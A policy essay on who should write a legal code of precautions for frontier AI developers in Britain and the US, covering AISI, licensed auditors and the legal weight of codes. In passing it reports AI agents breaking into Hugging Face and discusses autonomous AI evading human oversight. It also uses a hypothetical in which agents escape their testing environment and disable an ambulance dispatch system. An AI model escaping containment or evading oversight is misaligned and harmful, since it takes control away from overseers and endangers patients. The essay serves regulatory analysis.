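The second argument for separation is that AISI's roles could conflict. Suppose AISI tested the hospital model before release and missed the weakness that the attacker later used. If it had also written the code, it would have reason at the trial to defend both its testing and its code. It could blame the developer for poor precautions when the real fault was that the code's testing rule was too lenient. Or it could play down the weakness because its own testers had missed it. The developer would also tell the court that AISI had examined the model and raised no objection.

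Some regulators nevertheless combine several of these roles. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine companies that break the duties those codes explain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights and ControlAI would likewise each give one body the power to set codes and to punish wrongdoing. A practical advantage of combining the roles is that officials who have tried to enforce a rule know which of its words companies exploit, and can correct the next version.

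The Tony Blair Institute's preferred model is the National Data Guardian, which produces guidance on health data independently of the health department. The Information Commissioner's Office has the regulatory powers, and the Guardian has none. This example is useful for AISI's case because it shows that a body can write guidance without enforcing it. However, the Information Commissioner also publishes codes, so the example does not show that an enforcer should never write guidance.

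The most dangerous combination of roles is writing the code and judging compliance with it. A criminal trial already separates them, because the court would judge compliance even if AISI had written the whole code. Finding independent expert witnesses would still be a problem, because few people outside the companies have tested several unreleased frontier models, and many of those who have work for AISI. A court that relied on them would be asking AISI staff whether AISI's own code was sound. Independent verifiers, whom both the business committee and the Prime Minister want, could give courts other experts to call.

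If a minister makes the final decision, the minister's other responsibilities can also influence it. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that one of his first acts in the job had been to negotiate for 100,000 advanced AI chips to be placed in Britain, and that most of the government's effort had gone into spreading the use of AI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). A minister can properly promote an industry, but one who is courting AI companies may be reluctant to sign a demanding code for them. A regulator with a narrower job would feel less of that pressure.

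Role conflict is therefore a good reason for AISI not to bring cases or certify compliance. It is a weaker objection to AISI drafting a code, especially if another body must approve the draft and the defence can call experts who had no part in writing it.

### What developers might stop sharing

The Tony Blair Institute compared AISI to America's NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, two technical bodies that do not regulate. It argued that companies collaborated with AISI because they trusted it, and that becoming a regulator would undermine that trust.

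At present, a developer can show AISI an unfinished model, explain which safeguards worry its engineers, and get a list of weaknesses to fix. If prosecutors could later use that list, the developer's lawyers would want to approve each conversation. They might offer a finished model instead of an early one, answer only the questions asked, and give AISI a week instead of a month. This guardedness would also make the code worse, because AISI would know less about what good developers do and where their safeguards fail.

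This reaction was a prediction rather than something the paper had observed. The paper's contributors included policy staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, whose companies had an obvious interest in keeping AISI without powers, although the paper said that contributors did not endorse every point. The prediction is still plausible, because even companies without malicious motives may avoid creating evidence against themselves.

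However, the proposal in the same paper would have caused much of the loss of cooperation it was meant to prevent. AISI would have publicly reported which developers complied, shared information with sector regulators, and supplied evidence for ministers' penalties. A developer's lawyers would care about how AISI's findings could be used, whichever body imposed the penalty. Separating the adviser from the enforcer protects cooperation only if the law also limits what information they can share.

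Parliament could, for example, bar prosecutors from using the results of voluntary tests against the company that supplied the model. This would encourage candour, but it could also keep important evidence from the court. If AISI had told the hospital model's developer about a serious jailbreak three weeks before release, and the developer had ignored the warning, the court ought to know. A narrower rule could protect early research discussions but let the court see AISI's formal warnings and the developer's replies.

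A power to compel access would also help, because developers could no longer punish AISI by withholding their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a power as the second gap it identifies. Relying on goodwill already causes problems. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The companies' goodwill also doesn't help much when Washington asks them to withhold a model, as it reportedly did in September.

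A legal power would reduce these problems without removing them. An Act can force a company to provide a model, but it can't as easily make an engineer volunteer that a safeguard looks fragile. Most leading developers are also American or Chinese, and the committee describes them as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. That slightly overstates the legal limits, since Parliament has already applied the bribery offence to foreign companies that do business in Britain, but it is more accurate about enforcement. If the UK government ordered a developer to hand over a model and the US government asked it not to, the developer would probably follow the US request.

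The Tony Blair Institute raised two further difficulties. Extensive demands from Britain could encourage other countries to make the same ones, which would expose commercial secrets to more governments. And slowing a model's release only in Britain would do little for safety, because attackers could still get the model elsewhere.

None of this is a strong objection to AISI drafting the code. A code draws on what AISI has learned from many companies and need not expose any one of them. The main threat to cooperation is that a company's own test results could be used in a case against it, and that threat would exist whoever wrote the code if prosecutors had access to AISI's files.

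### From draft to published code

Under the divided procedure, the institute drafts the code and a regulator or minister decides whether to issue it. Versions of this procedure already exist in Britain's telecoms security code and in the American split between workplace safety research and rule-making. No Act sets out such a procedure for AI, but it would probably follow steps already used for other codes.

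AISI would first draft the precautions with help from government lawyers and prosecutors. The draft should include the evidence and the main alternatives. One danger is that a political decision could be hidden in a technical number. Another is that officials could soften the draft before anyone outside saw it, because AISI is part of the department whose minister may issue the code. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to avoid the fate of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that was promised independence but never got it. Publishing AISI's first draft would make interference easier to spot.

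Consultation would follow. Developers know things AISI does not, such as how much a test costs and whether it would disrupt a release. Hospitals and other likely victims would have different views on how much delay is acceptable. The companies could easily dominate the consultation because they have more specialists and more money at stake than anyone else. They could also gain by asking for more time. Even NIST's voluntary misuse guidelines seem to be unfinished. A fixed closing date and published replies to the main objections would help, although a complicated code would still take months.

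The draft would then go to the issuing body. A minister could act quickly and is answerable to Parliament, but might weaken the code to please a developer planning an investment, or fail to issue it. If the minister could only approve the draft or return it with published reasons, people would at least know who had changed it. But if neither the institute nor the minister gave way, the draft could go back and forth while developers released new models with no code in force.

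A regulator would be further from daily politics than a minister, but Britain has no obvious one for frontier AI. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, and several warned MPs and peers in February 2026 that statutory powers would not be enough without funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Tony Blair Institute noted that in 2024 the government had allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI capabilities and £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade. A regulator without comparable expertise might approve whatever AISI sent it.

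*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI paper, proposes a new principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. That regulator would be a more natural body to issue the code, but the Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up. A minister could issue the first version and hand the job to the regulator later.

Parliament might also have to see the code before it took effect. Under the lighter of its usual procedures, the code would take effect unless either House objected within a set period, while under the stricter one both Houses would have to approve it. Members can normally reject such a document but not amend it, so an MP who disliked only the 40-hour figure would have to accept the figure or reject the whole code. Few members could judge the figure unaided. A select committee could do better, since it can question AISI, the developers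 and their critics together, as the business committee did in October.

Once the minister published the code, developers would need time to comply, though preferably less than the almost ten months allowed for the fraud guidance. A court would need to know which version was in force when the developer made its decision. The Act would determine how much the court had to defer to that version.

Publishing the details of an AI safety test can help attackers find gaps in the test, and can let a developer train a model to pass without making it much safer. AISI could keep some test material secret, but it would be unfair to convict a company for breaking a requirement it could not read. The sensible compromise is to publish what the developer must achieve and how testers will measure it, but keep the particular attacks secret.

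Revision would be the hardest part. If every change had to go through drafting, consultation, ministerial approval and Parliament, the code would always be behind the technology. It would help to put principles in an Act and detail in codes, as the human rights committee prefers, and the code itself could be divided the same way. The minister and Parliament would approve the level of protection, and AISI could update the technical annex on how to test for it. This would be fast, but it would return some real power to AISI. The Act would need to limit how far an annex could raise a developer's costs before the minister had to approve it again.

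### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

During this debate, the government moved to take some powers for itself. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They wanted to address loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight, and to consider how companies should identify and report near misses as well as actual harm. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were already working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

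A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Its stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government left further detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act, and promised to consult industry.

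The powers may be much broader than that description suggests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies are. On that reading, the government would hold the powers, but AISI would be an obvious choice to carry out the tests. AISI would then have legal backing that its present access agreements lack, but developers would also have more reason to treat its staff as inspectors, which supporters of a purely advisory AISI hoped to avoid.

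The clause was not yet law when Smith wrote on 24 October. In its report of 18 November, the business committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models and of mandatory incident reporting among the UK's gaps. Even after the bill passes, companies will not know exactly what they must report or hand over until the regulations are issued. The incident reports could help AISI draft better precautions against an attack like the one on the hospital. But the clause's stated purpose is to investigate and prevent incidents, and a minister would need a separate power to issue a code that a court could use to judge the developer.

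## The case for leaving the benchmark to companies, private verifiers or courts

Some people oppose any state-written code, whether an institute or a minister issues it, but for different reasons. Supporters of self-regulation think an official code would burden developers and hold back better practice, while supporters of strong liability think it would let developers off too easily. Making the code more lenient would ease the first group's worries but confirm the second's, so a drafter cannot satisfy both. A third group wants government-licensed private auditors to check each developer instead.

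### Self-regulation and the Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House after their chief executives met President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies promised to use internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. They also accepted outside evaluation in broad terms and agreed that an independent board-level committee would review progress reports on the controls.

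The White House announced no way to enforce the pact, which Trump called "morally binding" and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called a start. Duball mentions no role for CAISI in setting the terms of the outside evaluations or checking that they take place.

Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. That is true for most officials, but AISI and CAISI employ people whose job is to examine them, so it is at least as good an argument for using the institutes. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the pact "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A court would certainly still need to know how good the controls have to be.

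The best argument against an official definition of adequate precautions is that it could lock in outdated practices. Suppose a code requires 40 hours of attack by human experts, and a developer then finds that a thousand AI agents can search for jailbreaks more thoroughly overnight. The company would still have to pay for the 40 hours, and might drop the better test to save money. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly praises a bill for avoiding "baking detailed technical standards into law", because capabilities and best practices change.

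This objection is strong against putting numbers in an Act, but weaker against a code that an institute can revise, especially one that accepts equivalent methods, as NIST's draft misuse guidelines do. But the slow progress of those guidelines suggests that an institute might not revise its code quickly, even if it has the power to.

A code could also burden smaller companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a federal framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. It reportedly covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Smaller and open-source labs fear that such frameworks will steer customers to closed models that appear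 to have government approval. A code could exempt small firms, as the UK fraud offence does. Self-regulation would not obviously burden them less, however, since six very large companies signed the Joint Commitment and will presumably shape what counts as normal.

The recent record of self-policing is not encouraging either. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A board committee might have stepped in, but only if someone had told it about the concerns.

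### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed that private auditors check the developers. Under their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), CAISI would license these auditors as "independent verification organizations".

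The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue by the same measure was more than $500 million, would need an auditor.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The attack in the hospital case would probably fall outside this definition, because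 a stranger directed it.

Within a year of the Act's passage, a large developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework would explain how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, tests models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also cover outside assessment, protection of model weights and responses to incidents. Every frontier developer would have to publish the results of its risk assessments when it released a new model. Each would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

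A firm that wanted to become an auditor would send CAISI a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that developers corrected any faults. Before granting a licence, CAISI's director would have to find that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks. The director would have to revoke the licence if the firm lost its independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

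Auditors would report every six months, or more often if the director required it. They would have a legal right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, subject to reasonable security limits. Neither AISI nor CAISI has that right today.

CAISI's guidance would stay voluntary. Section 102 would give the institute a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year for its work, but its standard-setting duties are to develop guidelines, best practices and "voluntary standards". A developer would have to explain how its framework incorporated national and international standards, but would not have to adopt any particular CAISI standard. The draft would also bar governments from using information a company shared with CAISI under these duties to regulate the activity concerned. That limit would serve the same purpose as the separation the Tony Blair Institute wanted for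 AISI.

However, section 111 would let the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting CAISI's director, make regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk. A secretary who used that power fully could issue something close to a code of precautions, and CAISI would be the obvious drafter. The power, the auditing scheme and the section establishing CAISI would all expire after three years. Since developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor, audits might run for only about two years before Congress had to renew the scheme.

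### What the auditors could not compel

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's AI agents could attack a chain of hospitals without human direction, and recommends stronger safeguards. The company has 30 days to send CAISI the main findings, its planned response, and the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within another 14 days it must tell the auditor what action it has taken, "if any", so a company that reported taking none would still meet both deadlines.

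Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would penalise failing to hire an auditor, denying access, failing to report or keep records, and misrepresenting the outcome, but not leaving an inadequate safeguard in place. Section 111 would penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer with a weak framework could avoid that penalty by following it. An auditor could refer violations to the Attorney General, and would have to do so within seven days if one posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But ignoring the auditor's advice would not in itself be a violation.

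One possible exception is the clause that would require the director to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might be broad enough to let CAISI order a developer to fix a fault. But only auditors would hold licences, so the clause may apply only to them.

Each developer would also choose its own auditor and presumably pay the bill, so an auditor known for strictness could lose customers to a more lenient one. The draft's conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence would help, but they would work much better if CAISI could tell when an audit was too lenient.

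### The draft after the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would also have barred states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

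On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The Act keeps the auditors but has an Under Secretary license them, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Only "very large" developers would need an auditor. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the thresholds for that group at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so a less wealthy company with an equally dangerous model would not have to be audited.

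The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

If this bill doesn't pass within weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House under Democratic control. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But President Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, and a new bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

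### The fear of a shield

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, was unimpressed by the Joint Commitment. Pascal told NPR, in remarks quoted by Duball, that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans was through "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. This is a reason to oppose a code that would replace liability, but not every code, since Pascal also wants regulation.

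In the hospital case, suppose a code requires experts to spend 40 hours attacking the model, and they do so without finding a universal jailbreak. The next day an employee discovers that the model will help with a cyberattack if the request is in an obscure language, and the developer releases it anyway. If the code is a safe harbour, a rule protecting anyone who follows it from liability, the developer would not be liable. Every company would then have a reason to do only the minimum and to lobby to keep it low.

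The House draft contains such a shield for auditors, but not for developers. If a catastrophe followed an audit, the licensed auditor would be immune from claims over the loss. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had met its obligations and followed the director's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Following CAISI's guidance, which is voluntary for developers, would thus protect auditors in court. There is a reasonable case for this, because few firms would audit a model that might kill thousands if one mistake could bankrupt them. But an auditor with so little liability might approve a model too readily.

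Leaving the benchmark to the courts would avoid shields, and the courts may soon have a chance to develop a benchmark. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. They allege a breach of a computer-access and fraud law, and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. A judgment could help clarify how securely a developer must contain its agents, but it would rest on the facts of one unusual incident.

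Developers dislike this uncertainty. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited a lack of clarity about which laws might apply. Supporters of liability could answer that uncertainty makes companies more careful. It may also make them more secretive, if their lawyers advise engineers not to write their worries down.

A code could reduce the uncertainty without granting immunity if courts treated it as evidence. The 40 hours of testing would then count in the developer's favour and the employee's discovery would count against the developer, but the court could still find the precautions inadequate. The House draft would allow this in civil cases because it would preserve "any remedy existing under the common law" of the states, so a developer with a clean audit could still face a negligence claim.

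Treating the code only as evidence is a good answer to the fear that it would shield companies from liability, but it has drawbacks. Developers would lose the guarantee that many of them want. Convicting a company that had followed an official code exactly would seem harsh unless it knew, or should have known, that the code was not enough. Judges and juries would also have to be willing to look past an impressive certificate. Parliament or Congress could choose from several grades of legal effect between mere evidence and full immunity.

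### What to measure against

An auditor who spends six months inside a company still needs a standard to judge its findings against. In the House draft, that standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of each.

That test may be far too easy to pass. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, and the benefits of almost any popular model would outweigh that on paper. The model would pass even if another week's work on its safeguards could have halved the risk, which a court would want to know when deciding whether the developer took adequate precautions.

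The draft leaves CAISI to fill the gap when it licenses auditors. If one applicant proposes 20 hours of attacks by experts, another 40 and a third 400, the director must decide which plans are adequate. Approving all three would let developers hire the cheapest auditor. Rejecting the first would set a minimum, but through a licensing decision rather than a published code that developers, hospitals and American legislators could debate.

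The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a version of licensed verification in which CAISI would decide what risk is acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Its author is from Fathom, a group that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, and presents CAISI's role as a strength. This arrangement is more reassuring than letting companies decide, but it puts an institute back in charge of much of the benchmark.

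The outside evaluators promised in the Joint Commitment will need criteria too, and the companies could end up supplying those criteria. If there were no code, expert witnesses in court would probably cite whatever AISI and CAISI had already published.

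## What legal weight a code can have when its author has no powers

An expert witness could cite AISI's published work in a British trial today, and the court would decide how much weight to give it. Parliament could guarantee a code of precautions more weight only by referring to it in an Act. AISI would not need any powers of its own, because the code's force would come from the Act.

Under British workplace safety law, a code can have legal weight even if the body that wrote it has no legal powers. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, approve codes of practice "whether prepared by it or not". It can approve all or part of a code that another organisation has already issued, so a trade body or a research institute could write the text. Approval gives a code the same strong effect in criminal trials, whoever wrote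 it.

Before approving a code, the Executive must consult other public bodies and get the Secretary of State's consent. It must then issue a written notice stating when the approval takes effect and which legal duties the code explains. AISI could not take any of these steps, but it would not have to if its role were only to draft the code.

AISI might not have to wait for an AI bill. Approved codes can already explain an employer's duty to protect people outside its workforce from risks its business creates. In theory, the Executive could approve an AISI document about stopping AI agents from interfering with hospital equipment. This would stretch the role of a workplace regulator, and the document could cover only risks to health and safety, so a purpose-built Act would be much better.

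### From ordinary evidence to a safe harbour

A code with no Act behind it is just evidence of good practice. A prosecutor could call an expert to say that careful developers follow it, and the defence could call another to say they don't. The practices AISI published in October 2026 have this status.

Guidance under section 9 of the *Bribery Act 2010* has slightly more standing, because Parliament told a minister to publish it, though it didn't specify how much weight courts should give it. The Ministry of Justice's web page *Bribery Act 2010 guidance* presents it as helping firms understand "the sorts of procedures" they can adopt. Kenneth Clarke, then the justice secretary, commended it as "a helping hand" in his foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010* (2011). A court would probably take the guidance seriously, but a firm that followed all of it could still be convicted.

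Parliament was more specific about the Highway Code, the official rules for road users. Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, breaking the Code is not in itself a crime, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the breach as "tending to establish or negative any liability". Defendants can therefore use it too. In a Court of Appeal case published by The National Archives, three men had stayed too near their car on a flyover, and their opponents argued that they were partly to blame because they had not followed the Code's advice to move away. An AI code with the same status might let a developer defend a claim by pointing to advice that a hospital had ignored.

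The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* gives courts less choice about whether to consider guidance. Section 330 makes it an offence for people in certain businesses to fail to report money laundering that they know about, suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect. The Act's official notes describe "reasonable grounds" as a negligence test, so guidance helps a court decide what a careful person would have noticed. The court "must consider whether he followed any relevant guidance" that the Treasury had approved and that was available at the time, but it does not have to reach the same conclusion as the guidance.

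An institute could not issue guidance under section 330, because the guidance has to come from a supervisory authority or from a body that regulates or represents the defendant's trade, and AISI and CAISI are neither. If Parliament copied this section into an AI Act, it would have to name the institute as an issuer or have another body issue the code.

Approved workplace safety codes have the strongest legal effect of these British examples. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, breaking a code is not itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that a defendant broke a relevant provision, the matter it deals with "shall be taken as proved unless the court is satisfied" that the defendant met the legal duty another way. A company can use its own method, but if prosecuted, it must be able to show that the method was good enough. NIST's draft misuse guidelines would suit this rule because they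 accept equivalent methods.

A safe harbour protects companies that follow the code, but usually leaves those that depart from it no worse off. Britain's bribery and fraud offences have no safe harbour. Ohio and Texas have each passed a law that gives companies a defence if they follow certain NIST documents, although NIST regulates nobody in either state.

### Two American defences based on NIST documents

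Ohio's law, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* in the Ohio Revised Code, protects businesses from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) that blame a data breach on poor security. To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Three of the six general frameworks the law lists are NIST publications or sets of them. The programme must also suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of better tools, so a small dentist's office would not need a bank's defences.

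Proving that a programme conforms may be difficult. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A developer relying on an AI code would face the same problem. It could say that it had tested its model as the code recommended, but the other side could argue that the testers were incompetent.

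Texas's law, the Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly bans deliberate abuses, such as developing a system that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state attorney general can sue, and a company can avoid the suit by fixing the violation within 60 days of being notified and documenting the fix. Otherwise, penalties can reach $200,000 for each violation that the court finds incurable.

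The Texas law mentions NIST's profile for managing the risks of generative AI, but lawyers disagree about the legal effect. The law firm Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a protection by itself. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives a narrower reading, in which compliance protects a company only if the company also found the violation by reviewing its own risks.

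The narrower reading fits section 552.105(e) better. The NIST clause is one of four listed ways in which a defendant "discovers a violation", and it ends with the words "an internal review process". A company that complied with NIST's profile but learned of its violation from a newspaper would therefore have trouble using the defence. Texas also presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, whether or not the company consulted NIST's guidance.

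Ohio and Texas show that a legislature can use a technical body's work without making that body a regulator. They also show that the legal effect depends heavily on how the statute refers to that work, since even an excellent code would not help a Texas developer who misread the clause that mentions it.

### One skipped test

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and wants its engineers to start using it immediately. AISI's code recommends that an independent team first spend a week checking whether the model's agents can escape from their testing environment. The developer skips that test and relies on a two-day check by its own staff. Ten days later, the agents escape and shut down an ambulance service's dispatch system for six hours, and several patients are seriously harmed.

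Suppose also that Parliament has created a failure-to-prevent offence that covers serious harm caused by a developer's own model. The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model caused the harm. The developer would then have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable precautions in place. The whole example is invented, including the offence. The table shows how each type of provision would affect the argument about the skipped test.

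| Legal effect of the code | How the court treats the skipped test | What the developer needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | The prosecution may call an expert to say that careful developers run the test | Persuade the court that two days of checks were reasonable |
| Official guidance with no stated weight, as under the *Bribery Act 2010* | The court decides how much the guidance matters | The same, but against advice that a minister has endorsed |
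| A document that parties may rely on, as under the *Road Traffic Act 1988* | The Act expressly lets the prosecution use the omission against the developer | Explain why it left out the test |
| Guidance the court must consider, as under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* | The court has to take the omission into account, but may still acquit | Explain the omission, knowing that the court cannot pass over it |
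| An approved code, with a rule adapted from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* | The court must find the precautions inadequate on this point unless the developer shows otherwise | Prove that the two-day check met the legal duty |
| A safe harbour | The developer cannot claim its protection | Fall back on the general defence of reasonable precautions |

If the code were treated as ordinary evidence, the developer would have a fair chance of acquittal, provided its staff had designed a good check and written down their reasons. Under the adapted workplace safety rule, it would probably be convicted unless those records were very persuasive. The Highway Code rule and the money laundering rule differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because few courts would ignore an official code once the prosecution had pointed to it.

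Parliament would need to write a new rule rather than copy section 17 into the new offence. Section 17 treats as proved something that the prosecution would otherwise have to prove, but in a failure-to-prevent offence the developer already has to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The new rule might let a developer that departed from the code use the defence only if it showed that it had done something equally effective.

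Section 17 would make much more difference if Parliament chose a different offence that required the prosecution to prove the precautions were inadequate. With only ordinary evidence, the prosecution would have to convince the court beyond reasonable doubt that a careful developer would have run the week-long test. Under section 17, it could prove that the developer had not run the test, and the developer would then have to show that it had met its duty some other way.

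Suppose AISI runs the missing test after the accident and finds nothing. The bribery offence does not require the prosecution to prove that better procedures would have stopped the bribe, so under an AI offence modelled on it, a court could convict the developer even though the missing test would not have helped. An injured patient suing for negligence would normally have to show that the failure caused the injury, so AISI's result would seriously weaken the patient's case. Parliament might want to let the developer argue in a criminal trial, too, that the test would have made no difference.

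The results also change if the developer ran the full test and it missed the problem. A complete safe harbour would end the case in the developer's favour. Under the money laundering rule, the court would have to consider that the developer had followed the code. Section 17 and the Highway Code provision deal only with failures to follow a code, so neither requires a court to give credit for following one, although a court would surely listen to the argument. Developers who mainly want assurance that they are safe from prosecution would therefore get less from the workplace safety model than its strength suggests.

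Neither American law would settle this case. Ohio's defence applies only to claims about data breaches, and the agents shut down a dispatch system without stealing any data. The Texas bans target deliberate conduct, and nobody at the developer intended harm. Even if a ban applied, the attorney general could not collect a civil penalty over a system that "has not been deployed". The chapter does not define deployment, so the developer could argue that its own engineers' use of the model did not count as deployment.

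### Fair warning

A criminal law should let people know in advance what could get them convicted. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) describes this as a "fair opportunity to know the laws which apply to them". A technical code might not give developers that opportunity if it mixed requirements with aspirations, or if AISI revised it every few weeks.

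Britain had this problem during the Covid pandemic. The same Lords committee found that official statements had failed to separate public health advice from legal requirements, and that the government had presented some rules as law when no law existed, according to Local Government Lawyer. The Law Gazette reported the committee's finding that confusion about the new laws led to wrongful criminal charges. Police and prosecutors can make mistakes when a document's legal status is unclear, and they would know less about frontier AI than about a lockdown.

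This objection is a good reason to write the code carefully, but not to abandon it, because developers would have even less warning without one. If the Act required only "reasonable" precautions, the company in the example would have to guess whether a two-day check was enough, and would find out from the court after the accident. With a code recommending a week of independent testing, it would at least know what to expect.

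Some of the necessary care is already standard practice. The printed Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and softer words for advice. The workplace safety notice gives a date and identifies the duties concerned. Section 17 applies only if there was an approved code at the time of the alleged contravention, and the money laundering rule likewise concerns guidance from the relevant time. With similar wording in an AI Act, a court could not convict a developer by applying a code that took effect after the developer's decision.

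But these provisions cannot make a vague code useful. If AISI's text recommended only "sufficient testing by suitable experts", developers would learn no more from it than from the word "reasonable" in the Act.

### A crime defined by an unelected author

The House of Lords Constitution Committee considers it generally unacceptable to create new criminal offences through delegated legislation, the rules that ministers make under an Act. The objection is stronger for a research institute that few voters have heard of. The worry is that Parliament would pass an offence containing the word "reasonable" and AISI would decide what it meant.

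The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021) distinguishes guidance that simply assists people, guidance they must "have regard to", and guidance they must obey. The committee thought ministers should never have power to issue compulsory guidance, because a rule people must obey belongs in legislation. It also wanted Parliament to scrutinise guidance people must have regard to, since the law normally requires them to follow it unless they have cogent reasons not to.

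The bribery guidance only assists, and an AI code modelled on it would raise little difficulty because Parliament would still define the offence and a court would still decide whether the developer's precautions were adequate. Much the same is true of the Highway Code and money laundering models. A code with the effect of section 17 is much closer to compulsory guidance, although companies may still comply in other ways. In the ambulance case, a court could convict the developer because AISI chose a week instead of two days.

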